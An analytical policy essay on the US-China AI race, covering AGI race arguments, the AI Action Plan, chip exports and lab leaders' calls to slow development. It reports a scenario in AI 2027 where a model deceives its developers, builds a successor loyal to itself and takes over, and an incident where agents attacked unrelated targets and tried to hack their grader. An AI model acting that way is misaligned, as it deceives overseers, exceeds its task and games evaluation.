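The recommendation defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second goal is much more ambitious than the first and close to superintelligence, so Congress could have funded the programme without knowing which one the money was for.

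The commission also gave little evidence of a race to AGI. The key findings of its technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), put the United States ahead in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power. They described Chinese efforts to build advanced models and to use AI in the economy and the army, but identified no Chinese project to reach AGI first. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, nonetheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", in a story carried by ThePrint. The chapter made a stronger, more general argument that whoever leads in technologies with a first-mover advantage will tip the balance of power, but the commissioners did not show that AGI is one of those technologies.

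Two of the commissioners explained their reasoning in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). Michael Kuiken, who had put the idea to his colleagues, said they should assume China might surprise them at any time and not count on the intelligence agencies for a warning. Asked about the danger of humans losing control of AGI, he said he would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week". He added that there were risks along the way and that "we're gonna have to confront those issues". His first answer was about who should own AGI and did not address whether anyone could control it. Neither the recommendation's text nor the interview included a proposal for talks with China.

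On 21 January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". According to Transformer, the ad linked to a letter that warned of China's growing abilities and set out a five-point plan for winning. Transformer's summary of the letter does not mention talks with Beijing. Wang had a commercial interest in the subject, since he then headed Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models and had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. He had also told a House subcommittee that the country that puts AI into its armed forces fastest would win, a claim that does not depend on AGI.

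### Two warnings against a bid for dominance

Less than two months later, Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which rejected an American attempt to monopolise superintelligence. His co-authors were Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the NSCAI. The three accepted that superintelligence could let one country dominate the rest, but argued that a rival would try to stop the leading country's project, because the rival would face disaster whether that country succeeded or lost control of its AI.

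"Superintelligence Strategy" argued that a state could probably stop a rival's bid for AI dominance, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. The state could begin with spying, move on to cyberattacks that ruin training runs, and finally bomb the buildings. The paper called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War. It argued that MAIM already described the relationship between the great powers, and that governments should make that relationship more stable. It suggested spelling out which actions would draw which response, building data centres away from cities, and perhaps allowing inspections.

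On this account, a secret Manhattan Project for AGI looks unwise, since it would be hard to keep secret and would invite the attack it was meant to prevent. But MAIM differs considerably from nuclear deterrence, in which each side promises to respond after an unmistakable attack. Under MAIM, a government must decide beforehand that a particular training run is a bid for dominance, even though the same data centre may also be serving ordinary customers. If it guesses wrong, it will have attacked another country's technology industry for no reason. Sabotage may also only delay the project, and it may start a wider war.

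*Superintelligence Strategy* is still about competition, and it calls for making advanced chips in the United States and keeping them from adversaries. But it also gives the United States self-interested reasons to talk to China. Deterrence works badly when neither side knows what the other will tolerate, and both countries want to keep terrorists from getting AI that could help them make biological weapons. The United States could discuss both issues without giving up its lead, which makes the paper hard to reconcile with the view that safety talks are a concession.

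*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, makes its case through a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. In it, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to speed up its own research. Chinese spies steal one of its models early in 2027, and China's leading developer stays only a few months behind. That autumn OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model is deceiving them, and a small committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

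In one ending of AI 2027, the committee carries on because China is close behind. The model designs a successor that is loyal to it rather than to the company. American and Chinese AI systems then negotiate a peace that both governments welcome, and a jointly designed AI takes over and, in 2030, kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, the committee slows down, and researchers replace the model with ones whose reasoning they can follow. The United States pools its computing power to stay ahead, and people survive, although a handful of Americans end up with enormous power. AI 2027 presented both endings as forecasts and did not endorse the second as a plan.

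The race ending of "AI 2027" is a warning about the reasoning in Aschenbrenner's essay. In that ending, the governments reach an agreement only after AI systems have become the negotiators, when no human can check what the treaty does. A government that took this seriously would want to start talks with China early, while its own experts could still judge the terms. The slowdown ending offers some support for Aschenbrenner's reasoning, however, because the committee can pause only by using up part of an American lead.

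### The same assumptions, the opposite conclusion

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman answered the case for a government project in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They identified two assumptions behind it: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. Accepting both for the sake of argument, they concluded that a race would be extremely dangerous.

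A rational Chinese government that expected to become permanently defenceless would consider war or sabotage to prevent that, a danger Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described soon afterwards. The makers of a technology powerful enough to defeat any army might also fail to control it, particularly if they were in a hurry. If they did control it, whoever commanded it could escape the checks on power within the United States, and the country might lose the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

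Katzke and Futerman also argued that the two countries face a trust dilemma, or assurance problem, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Which description fits depends on how good it would be to race alone. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 80 per cent of outright victory and a catastrophe at zero. If its rival holds back, racing is the better choice only when the chance of catastrophe is below 20 per cent. Above that, even a purely selfish government should prefer an agreement it can trust.

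If the trust dilemma is the right description, safety diplomacy is less likely to be a concession, since an agreement would give the United States something it wants. Aschenbrenner could reply that wanting an agreement is not enough if nobody can enforce one, and that a government unsure of its rival would still race. That is a fair reply, but the question then becomes whether inspectors could detect a secret project in time, which research could help answer. The reply also doesn't address the other problem, because a rival afraid of American dominance is dangerous whether or not a treaty is possible.

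Someone who doubts that AGI would give any country a decisive advantage can reject both arguments. If that doubt is correct, an American lead would matter the way leads in chips or aircraft do, and China would have little reason to risk a war over it. Such a race might still be worth winning, but it would not justify large risks with safety.

### Readers in government

Few officials have said publicly which of these texts they have read. The clearest case is Vice President JD Vance, who told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if the danger looked serious enough, Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China might not pause as well. The same worry leads the committee in *AI 2027* into the race ending, which was meant as a warning.

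Ivanka Trump, who held no government post, recommended *Situational Awareness* on social media in September 2024, before her father returned to office. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a paper on how a national project might work, links to her post and credits Aschenbrenner with taking the Manhattan Project idea into the mainstream. That makes it plausible that the commission borrowed the idea from him, especially as its report came out five months after his essays, but no commissioner is on record as saying so.

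More people encountered these ideas than read the texts. According to Transformer, it became popular in Washington after ChatGPT to think that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Members of the commission have also gone into government. Helberg, who told Reuters that China was racing to AGI, became an under secretary of state in the second Trump administration. But others in the administration reject the premise that AGI is close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". An official who agrees with Krishnan can still want to win the race, but would need to define winning differently.

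### The forecasts and their authors by 2026

Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have done better than his political ones. In June 2024 the best model scored about 60 per cent on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions on which people with doctorates in the field scored about 80. He expected models to master it within a generation or two, and OpenAI's o1 outscored the experts that September. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked his dated predictions and also found those about computing and energy more convincing than those about political coalitions. Dubach noted that commercial deals and looser export controls run against the tighter security Aschenbrenner expected. By late 2026 the leading American labs were still separate private companies and had not merged into a national project. But Aschenbrenner's deadline for that project had not passed, nor had his date of the end of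 2027 for models that could do an AI researcher's job.

His prediction about the American lead matters more for the argument. He wanted a lead of about two years and said that two months would leave "no margin at all for safety". If the gap is a matter of months, as AI Frontiers estimates, the United States does not have the lead that his plan was going to use for safety. Someone who accepts his reasoning could conclude that the country should race harder, or equally that the plan has lost its main safety measure and needs another.

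*AI 2027* did not depend on AGI arriving in exactly 2027. A note added in November 2025 explained that 2027 had been the scenario's single most likely year for AGI at publication, and that its median estimates were somewhat later. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) has since moved on to other technologies. Its 2025 annual report asked Congress for a large quantum programme, on the grounds that whoever led in quantum technology and AI would control the encryption of the digital economy, as Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reported. *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper for the commission, still cites the 2024 definition of AGI but warns of a different risk. China could build an advantage from data gathered in its factories, using openly available models that need less compute, even if American controls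 on training chips succeed.

Some of these writers also have money or careers tied to the race. Wang left Scale in June 2025 to lead Meta's work on superintelligence. Aschenbrenner's fund, which mainly buys shares in energy, chip and data-centre companies, managed more than $1.5 billion by May 2026, according to Transformer. Lawfare had pointed out in August 2024 that he was raising money on the same thesis. He benefits if governments and companies build as fast as he predicted, which gives him a reason to keep predicting it. He also dated his forecasts, so readers can check them without trusting his motives.

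## The Trump administration's AI Action Plan

On 23 January 2025, three days after returning to office, Donald Trump made it US policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI and gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan, according to the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. He had already rescinded Biden's main order on AI. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which set the new policy, credited free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurs for the country's leadership. Sullivan had wanted the largest possible lead in a few technologies. Dominance is a broader aim, since a country can be far ahead in research while the rest of the world buys its technology from a competitor.

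Vice President JD Vance presented the policy at an AI summit in Paris on 11 February. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, the theme of an earlier summit. He promised that American AI would remain the world's gold standard and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said (The Washington Times, 2025). He said it would be won by building power plants and chip factories.

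Vance also promised to "close pathways" by which adversaries might obtain threatening AI, and told other governments that partnering with such regimes "never pays off in the long term", as Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* reported. He was mainly warning them against buying cheap technology from authoritarian states, and said nothing against talks about risk. He also asked for international rules that would foster AI rather than strangle it. But the United States did not sign the summit's joint statement, which more than 60 nations, including China, signed, according to the Associated Press (2025).

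### A race for the largest ecosystem

The plan came out on 23 July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". Three officials signed its introduction: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. They wrote in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI and had to win it, as it had won the space race. Their reason was that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits.

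The comparison with the space race is loose, since an ecosystem has no finish line. The plan does not mention AGI. Its theory of victory is that if other countries run American models on American chips, their engineers will learn American tools and their regulators will adopt American standards. This is plausible for standards and profits, which often follow from a large user base. The military benefit is harder to see, since a foreign hospital that uses an American model adds little to American power, and the three officials did not explain the connection.

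The plan's first pillar, innovation, is mostly about removing obstacles. Federal agencies were to repeal rules that hindered AI and consider withholding AI funds from states with burdensome regulations. The government would also encourage a "try-first" culture in slow-moving sectors such as healthcare, and openly available models, because they might become global standards. The second pillar, infrastructure, calls for faster permits for data centres, chip factories and power plants. It contrasts American energy capacity, which it describes as stagnant since the 1970s, with China's rapidly growing grid. The third, international diplomacy and security, covers exports, alliances and controls.

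America's AI Action Plan does address safety. It acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier AI are "poorly understood" and that this makes it hard to use where lives are at stake. It calls for the Pentagon's research agency to fund work on understanding and controlling AI systems, and for the government to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Like Sullivan's railway argument, the plan treats safety research as a way to use AI more widely.

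### What the plan asks for on China

The plan names China only a few times and more often refers to "adversaries" or "rivals". The text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) contains these recommendations on international bodies, export controls and Chinese models:

- The State and Commerce departments should use American influence in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to promote innovation and American values and to "counter authoritarian influence".
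- The Commerce Department should explore using location-verification features on advanced chips to make sure that they are not in "countries of concern", and should work with intelligence officials to catch smuggling.
- The department should write new controls on the sub-systems inside chipmaking machines, because existing rules mostly covered the complete machines.
- Allies should adopt American controls and not "backfill", or sell what American companies may not. If they do backfill, Washington should consider secondary tariffs, or use a rule that extends its controls to foreign goods made with American technology.
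- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, should study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. It should also look for back doors and other malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems.

CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It found that they performed worse than American models, repeated more of the Chinese Communist Party's misleading narratives, and were much easier to trick into following harmful instructions. The last finding would have been an obvious subject for a technical exchange with China, because a model that criminals can misuse endangers people in both countries. The plan treats such tests only as a way to protect Americans and measure the competition.

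In international bodies, the plan objects to burdensome regulations, vague codes of conduct that promote "cultural agendas" it opposes, and Chinese companies' attempts to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* concluded that the regulations and codes bothered the administration more than Chinese influence did, but still considered this neglected section the crux of US–China diplomacy on AI. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* welcomed the aim of countering China in these bodies but had reservations about the plan's tone towards other countries, which appear mostly as potential customers or as obstacles to bring into line.

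The plan does not mention talks with Beijing. Its section on responding to AI incidents covers American agencies and companies, and makes no provision for warning another government or hearing from one. This omission is only weak evidence that the administration saw talks as a concession, because the plan was written as instructions for federal departments and Trump likes to handle China himself. But the plan uses "diplomacy" to mean recruiting allies and customers, and an official who followed it exactly would have had no reason to contact a Chinese counterpart.

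One passage in the AI Action Plan gives a reason for safety talks with China, though the plan doesn't draw that conclusion. It says the risks found in American frontier models are likely to be a preview of what foreign adversaries will have "in the near future". If so, Chinese companies will soon own models that could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, and the United States would benefit if those companies knew how to prevent it. The plan instead proposes preparing defences at home and working with allies.

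### China's plan, three days later

On 26 July, three days after the American plan came out, Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and proposed a new global organisation for cooperation on AI. The Chinese plan was hardly a reply to Washington, since three days is too short to write such a document. PYMNTS's *US and China Chart Diverging Paths in Global AI Action Plans* describes it as built around consensus at the UN, respect for national sovereignty and narrowing the digital divide. The American plan centres instead on an alliance that uses American technology.

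The two governments competed for the support of third countries with different offers. Washington offered the best technology to buyers that met its security requirements, while Beijing offered a say in the rules and help with training and infrastructure, without asking countries to choose a side. China's offer also served its own interests, because a non-discriminatory system would not allow chip controls, and developing countries that buy Chinese technology have a majority at the UN.

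China's plan goes further than the American one on safety diplomacy, because it calls for international coordination on testing for risks, responding to incidents and making AI systems more transparent. None of this is binding, and the plan sets no limit on how powerful a Chinese model may be, so it does not prove that Beijing would accept real constraints. But the United States could easily have tested the offer by asking for details on incident response, which both plans covered.

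The American plan may also have made it harder for Chinese officials to argue for stricter rules on AI companies. They have to answer colleagues who fear falling behind, and the leading country has just described such rules as a handicap. Supporters of regulation in Washington face a similar problem, because their opponents often cite China.

### The refusal at the United Nations

The UN Security Council debated AI on 24 September 2025, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. In the UN transcript, Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that "we totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. He also described "so-called existential risk", along with social equity and "climate catastrophism", as an ideological fixation that endangered progress. CSIS's *What the UN Global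 Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* links the two positions, since an administration that doubts AI could cause a catastrophe has less reason to want rules to prevent one.

China's executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, had spoken just before him. Ma supported a central role for the UN, called for AI to remain under human control, and criticised those who erect "high fences around a small yard", Sullivan's old description of the chip controls. Russia's representative warned that the AI race could, like the arms race, pose an existential risk, though he doubted that the Security Council was the right place to discuss most of it. The governments' views on global governance matched their positions in the race, with the leading United States opposed to international oversight and its rivals in favour.

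Axios (2025) pointed out that this refusal might leave the United States outside any global agreement on dealing with AI disasters. Kratsios repeated the refusal at a summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), adding that the administration had repeatedly said the same.

Kratsios's New York speech left agreements between governments possible, however. He objected to control by international bodies, and he put his trust in the independence of nations and "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen". Trump later made an agreement with Xi in September 2026. But Kratsios had rejected the main subject that safety researchers wanted such an agreement to cover.

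### When winning came to mean market share

Sacks's test of victory, that 80 per cent of the world should use American technology, makes sense only if no one is about to win by other means. If AGI were a year away and decisive, market share would hardly matter. Sriram Krishnan's dismissal of imminent AGI was therefore an important part of the case. Sacks made a similar argument on social media in August 2025, writing that predictions of a rapid take-off had been wrong because the leading models were performing at similar levels and none was pulling away.

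Most AI developers write software for Nvidia's chips using CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and would have to redo much of that work to switch to another chip. Supporters of selling chips to China therefore argue that Chinese developers will keep improving software for Nvidia's chips as long as they can buy them. If Washington cuts them off, the argument goes, they will have to move to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Huawei would then get a large protected market, use the income to improve, and eventually compete with Nvidia abroad. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to the American technology stack.

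This reasoning applies better to Southeast Asia or the Gulf than to China. Other countries may well stay with whichever supplier they start with, but China's government has worked for years to end its dependence on American chips and can order its companies to buy local ones. It might let them use Nvidia's chips only until Huawei's are as good. The United States would then have supplied computing power without gaining the lasting dependence that was supposed to justify the sales. Lutnick's remark gave Beijing another reason to distrust the chips.

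Aschenbrenner's argument for denying China compute and Sacks's argument for selling it depend on opposite forecasts about AGI. Evidence that AI systems were starting to speed up AI research would considerably weaken Sacks's position. If the race is instead a long one for customers, there is more time for diplomacy, since a month's delay in one model would not decide the result.

### Nvidia's return to the Chinese market

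The policy changed several times in a year:

- On 15 April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the government had begun to require a licence for the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with Biden's 2023 limits. The company expected to lose $5.5 billion on unsold stock and commitments.
- On 14 July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences.
- In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.
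- On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent going to the United States. He excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.
- On 13 January 2026 the Commerce Department made this a formal rule, under which it would consider each application for an H200-class chip individually instead of presuming a refusal.

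Under the January rule, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and a seller may send China no more than half the volume it sells to American customers. The seller must also show that the exports will not cause shortages at home, and buyers must have procedures to keep the chips from military users. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so a tariff announced the next day allowed the government to collect its 25 per cent as the chips entered the country for testing.

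The H200 was a much bigger change than the H20. By the government's measure of processing power, it is more than six times as powerful as the H20 and over three times the limit the Biden administration set in 2022. It is a generation behind Nvidia's best chips, but companies can still train frontier models with it.

The Chinese government was reluctant to let companies buy Nvidia's chips. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in the H20, and mentioned American proposals to build tracking into chips. Eight days earlier, the Action Plan had recommended exploring location checks, so American policy on tracking chips was making it harder to carry out the policy of selling them to China. Chinese officials discouraged purchases, and Nvidia sold very few H20s that autumn. In January 2026 customs officers were reportedly turning H200s away, although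 Beijing then approved some purchases by large technology companies. Nvidia said in late February that it had received American licences for small quantities, had earned nothing from them, and did not know whether China would let the chips in. In March its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Chinese customers had placed orders and that the company was restarting production for them.

### Chips or talks as the real concession

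Opponents of the sales argue that exporting chips is riskier than the talks the administration was guarding against, because a government can leave a meeting at any time but cannot recall chips it has let out of the country. Compute is the resource China lacks most, and the Action Plan itself calls denying it to adversaries a matter of national security, yet the administration had promised to license the H20 nine days before the plan came out. Some of the critics were Republicans. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted by a large majority for a bill by its Republican chairman, Brian Mast, that would let Congress block such sales as it can block arms sales.

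Sacks and others in the administration replied that a total ban would help China more than sales would, because it would hand Huawei the Chinese market. Beijing obstructed imports of the H200, which gives their argument some support, since a government that saw the chip purely as a windfall would not have done so. But Chinese companies did want the chips, and Beijing may have been protecting Huawei while it waited for better terms.

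How much the sales hurt the US position depends on whether winning means reaching AGI first or keeping customers. An exchange of views or an incident channel does little harm under either definition, because such arrangements transfer no compute and slow no American company.

The administration does not seem to have considered using chip sales to get safety commitments from China. The published terms for the H200 require payment, testing and checks on buyers, but no commitments on AI safety. Chinese companies badly wanted the chips, and Washington asked for a quarter of the revenue. An official who believed in both the race and the risks might also have asked for access to Chinese safety tests, although Beijing's lukewarm response suggests that it would not have conceded much.

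### Thirty days' access in June 2026

In May 2026 the administration applied the same reasoning to a safety measure that did not involve China. The month before, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, a model it released only to selected partners because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the outgoing Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them. White House staff then drafted an order under which developers could voluntarily show such models to the government early. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives, but he cancelled. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). He reportedly changed his mind after calls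 from technology leaders and from Sacks, who had by then left his post (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June without a ceremony. The rejected draft had given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners, and some in the industry had wanted 14. The signed order allows up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that classified tests of hacking ability determine which models qualify, and that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The text in the Federal Register (2026) still describes the goal as strengthening both national security and "our global AI dominance".

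Thirty days of voluntary access would reduce the United States' lead very little, because companies can keep training their next model while officials examine the last one, and can decline access. If the president nearly abandoned even this because of China, he was objecting to delay in general, not to dealing with Beijing specifically. That makes an agreement on mutual limits look unlikely, though not an exchange of views.

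The order also showed how much events had changed the administration's position since Paris. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but complained that the White House had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". By August 2026 officials had settled how the reviews would work, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

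## Lab leaders on democratic and authoritarian AI, from 2024 to the 2026 call to slow down

Technology executives were arguing for an American lead in AI well before the Trump administration wrote its plan. The most prominent were Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who described AI as a contest between democratic and authoritarian governments. For two years they used this idea to ask for measures such as chip controls and new data centres. In September 2026 both called for AI development to slow down, and Trump refused because he wanted to stay ahead of China.

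### Two futures and a coalition

In *Who Will Control the Future of AI?*, a July 2024 article for The Washington Post, Altman wrote that either the United States and its allies would develop AI that spread its benefits widely, or authoritarian governments would use AI to tighten and extend their power. He wrote that there was "no third option". If the authoritarians led, he expected them to spy on their own citizens, develop new cyberweapons and force companies to share their users' data. His evidence was mainly about intentions, citing Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world and China's aim of leading by 2030.

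In the article, Altman called for better security at the labs, more data centres and power plants, clearer export rules, and new international norms for AI safety. He wrote that agreeing on norms would require the United States to engage with China and keep a dialogue going.

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* followed in October 2024 and was mostly about the good that AI could do, above all in medicine. He imagined a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, running as millions of copies, and called it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He saw no reason to think that such AI would favour democracy by itself, since it could improve propaganda and surveillance as easily as medicine. Democracies would have to tip the balance, and his best guess at how to do it was the entente strategy:

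1. A coalition of democracies secures its supply chain, builds AI quickly, and delays its adversaries by keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from them.
2. It turns the resulting lead, even a temporary one, into military superiority.
3. It offers the benefits of AI to more and more countries, in return for their support in promoting democracy.
4. The remaining adversaries become isolated, until they do better by giving up the competition and accepting the same terms.

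Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, as Aschenbrenner had a few months earlier. The strategy ends in a bargain with China, but only after the coalition has effectively won. It doesn't rule out earlier talks about accidents or terrorism, though these wouldn't advance it, and an agreement to slow down would work against its first step. Its weakness, like that of Aschenbrenner's plan, is that adversaries would have to wait quietly for the offer.

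### After DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best and had apparently cost much less to build. Many people concluded that the chip controls had failed, but Amodei disagreed in his post *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025), a short notice of the post, added that Chinese chipmaking was reportedly about five years behind.

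Amodei argued that the cost of reaching a given level of AI had been falling severalfold a year, so DeepSeek's low costs roughly fit the trend. He expected companies to spend the savings on better models and still want every chip they could get. He also expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips. If China could get that many, it and the United States would both have such AI, and China might then pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have the technology, at least for a while, and they might make their lead last by using AI to build better AI.

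Amodei's claim about costs was well founded, since his own company was paying them. His claim that the United States would probably lose a military contest from a level start was conjecture. If it is true, parity is already a defeat for the United States, and so is any agreement that leaves the two countries level. Amodei did say that the controls were meant to prevent Chinese military dominance, not to keep the Chinese from AI's benefits in science and medicine.

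OpenAI made a more commercial argument that March in its submission to the White House on the Action Plan. It called DeepSeek state-subsidised and state-controlled, and took R1 as a sign that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. It also warned that Beijing could force DeepSeek to hand over data or alter its models to cause harm. Beijing's ability to do this is a good reason to keep DeepSeek's models out of power stations, but it is weak evidence of who is winning the race.

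The submission's boldest request was for American law to let AI companies train on copyrighted works. OpenAI argued that the race was "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones could not. The New York Times was suing OpenAI at the time for training on its articles. OpenAI also asked for relief from state AI laws. Its five proposals covered regulation, exports, copyright, infrastructure and the government's own use of AI, but did not include the dialogue with China that Altman had thought necessary eight months earlier.

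### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of AI, on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. One remedy was to keep chips from China. In a passage that SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted, Amodei argued that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that the "country of geniuses" would very probably arrive within those years. He saw "no reason to give a giant boost" to China's AI industry in the meantime. On this view, a chip sold to China in 2026 does far more damage than one sold in 2032, which is more or less the opposite of what Sacks believed.

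The essay called AI an existential risk but ruled out slowing or stopping it. According to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026), Amodei thought at the time that doing so was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on without restraint if democracies slowed down.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, sets out two scenarios. In the first, Washington stops chip smuggling and other ways around export controls, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second it doesn't, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China then gains by adopting AI faster, in its army as well as its economy. Chinese military hackers get into more of the world's infrastructure, and cheap data centres built by Huawei and Alibaba spread through poorer countries. The paper estimates that American models were "at least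 several months" ahead in 2026, so the second scenario is not very different from the present gap lasting another two years.

Anthropic's evidence is strongest on chips. By one analysis it cites, Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. To explain how Chinese labs stay close despite this gap, the company points to federal charges against three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, for diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. It also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which US export controls don't cover. And it accuses Chinese labs of "distillation attacks", in which they open thousands of fraudulent accounts with American companies and train their own models on the answers they get from the American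 ones.

There is less evidence about what China would do with a lead. Anthropic's paper describes facial recognition and biometric data collection in Xinjiang, and the Chinese army's use of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The surveillance in Xinjiang is strong evidence that the Communist Party would use better AI for repression at home. But the United States also uses AI in its armed forces, and the paper's warning about repression around the world is based mostly on China's exports of surveillance technology.

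Anthropic also argues on safety grounds that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models sooner and with less testing, and would make governments reluctant to regulate. It adds that Chinese labs take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation as of the previous year. In CAISI's tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

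These are good reasons to talk to the Chinese labs, and Anthropic supports dialogue on safety "when possible". But it thinks talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage. Governments with more leverage do often get better terms, though the American lead did not bring them in Geneva. A country two years behind also has less to fear from its own models than the leader does, and more reason to suspect that any limit is a way to keep it behind.

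In June, Amodei returned to the subject of the coalition in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He rejected the idea that the point of AI policy was to spread an American technology stack, and compared AI to nuclear weapons. He wrote that a country with 100 million virtual geniuses could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drones and weapons research, and that an opponent three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Even in Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, the gap is less than three years.

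In this version, coalition members would share chips and deny them to adversaries, defend each other, and follow compatible rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. Each member would have to reject AI-powered repression. "Ideally, the entire world would eventually join," he wrote, so China could join if it changed much of how it governs. He proposed no separate agreement on risk with China under its current system.

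But in the June essay, Amodei did accept that safety might delay an American model. He wanted an AI equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Outside tests would be mandatory for the most powerful models, and the government could block their release. He added that stricter measures might become necessary, perhaps soon.

### The call of 12 September 2026

Three months later he thought that time had come. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, so that safety work could keep up. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, on targets unrelated to their task,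 including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His own staff had also put pressure on him. Puel reports that Anthropic employees had warned that week that AI's current course could lead to human extinction. Leicht and Singer (2026) report in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking for the tools to deliberately pace automated AI development.

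The plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order. In the first, every frontier company gives outside evaluators employee-level access so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step immediately, whatever its rivals did. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments because competition law may block such agreements. In the third, the United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", and take the difficulty of verification seriously.

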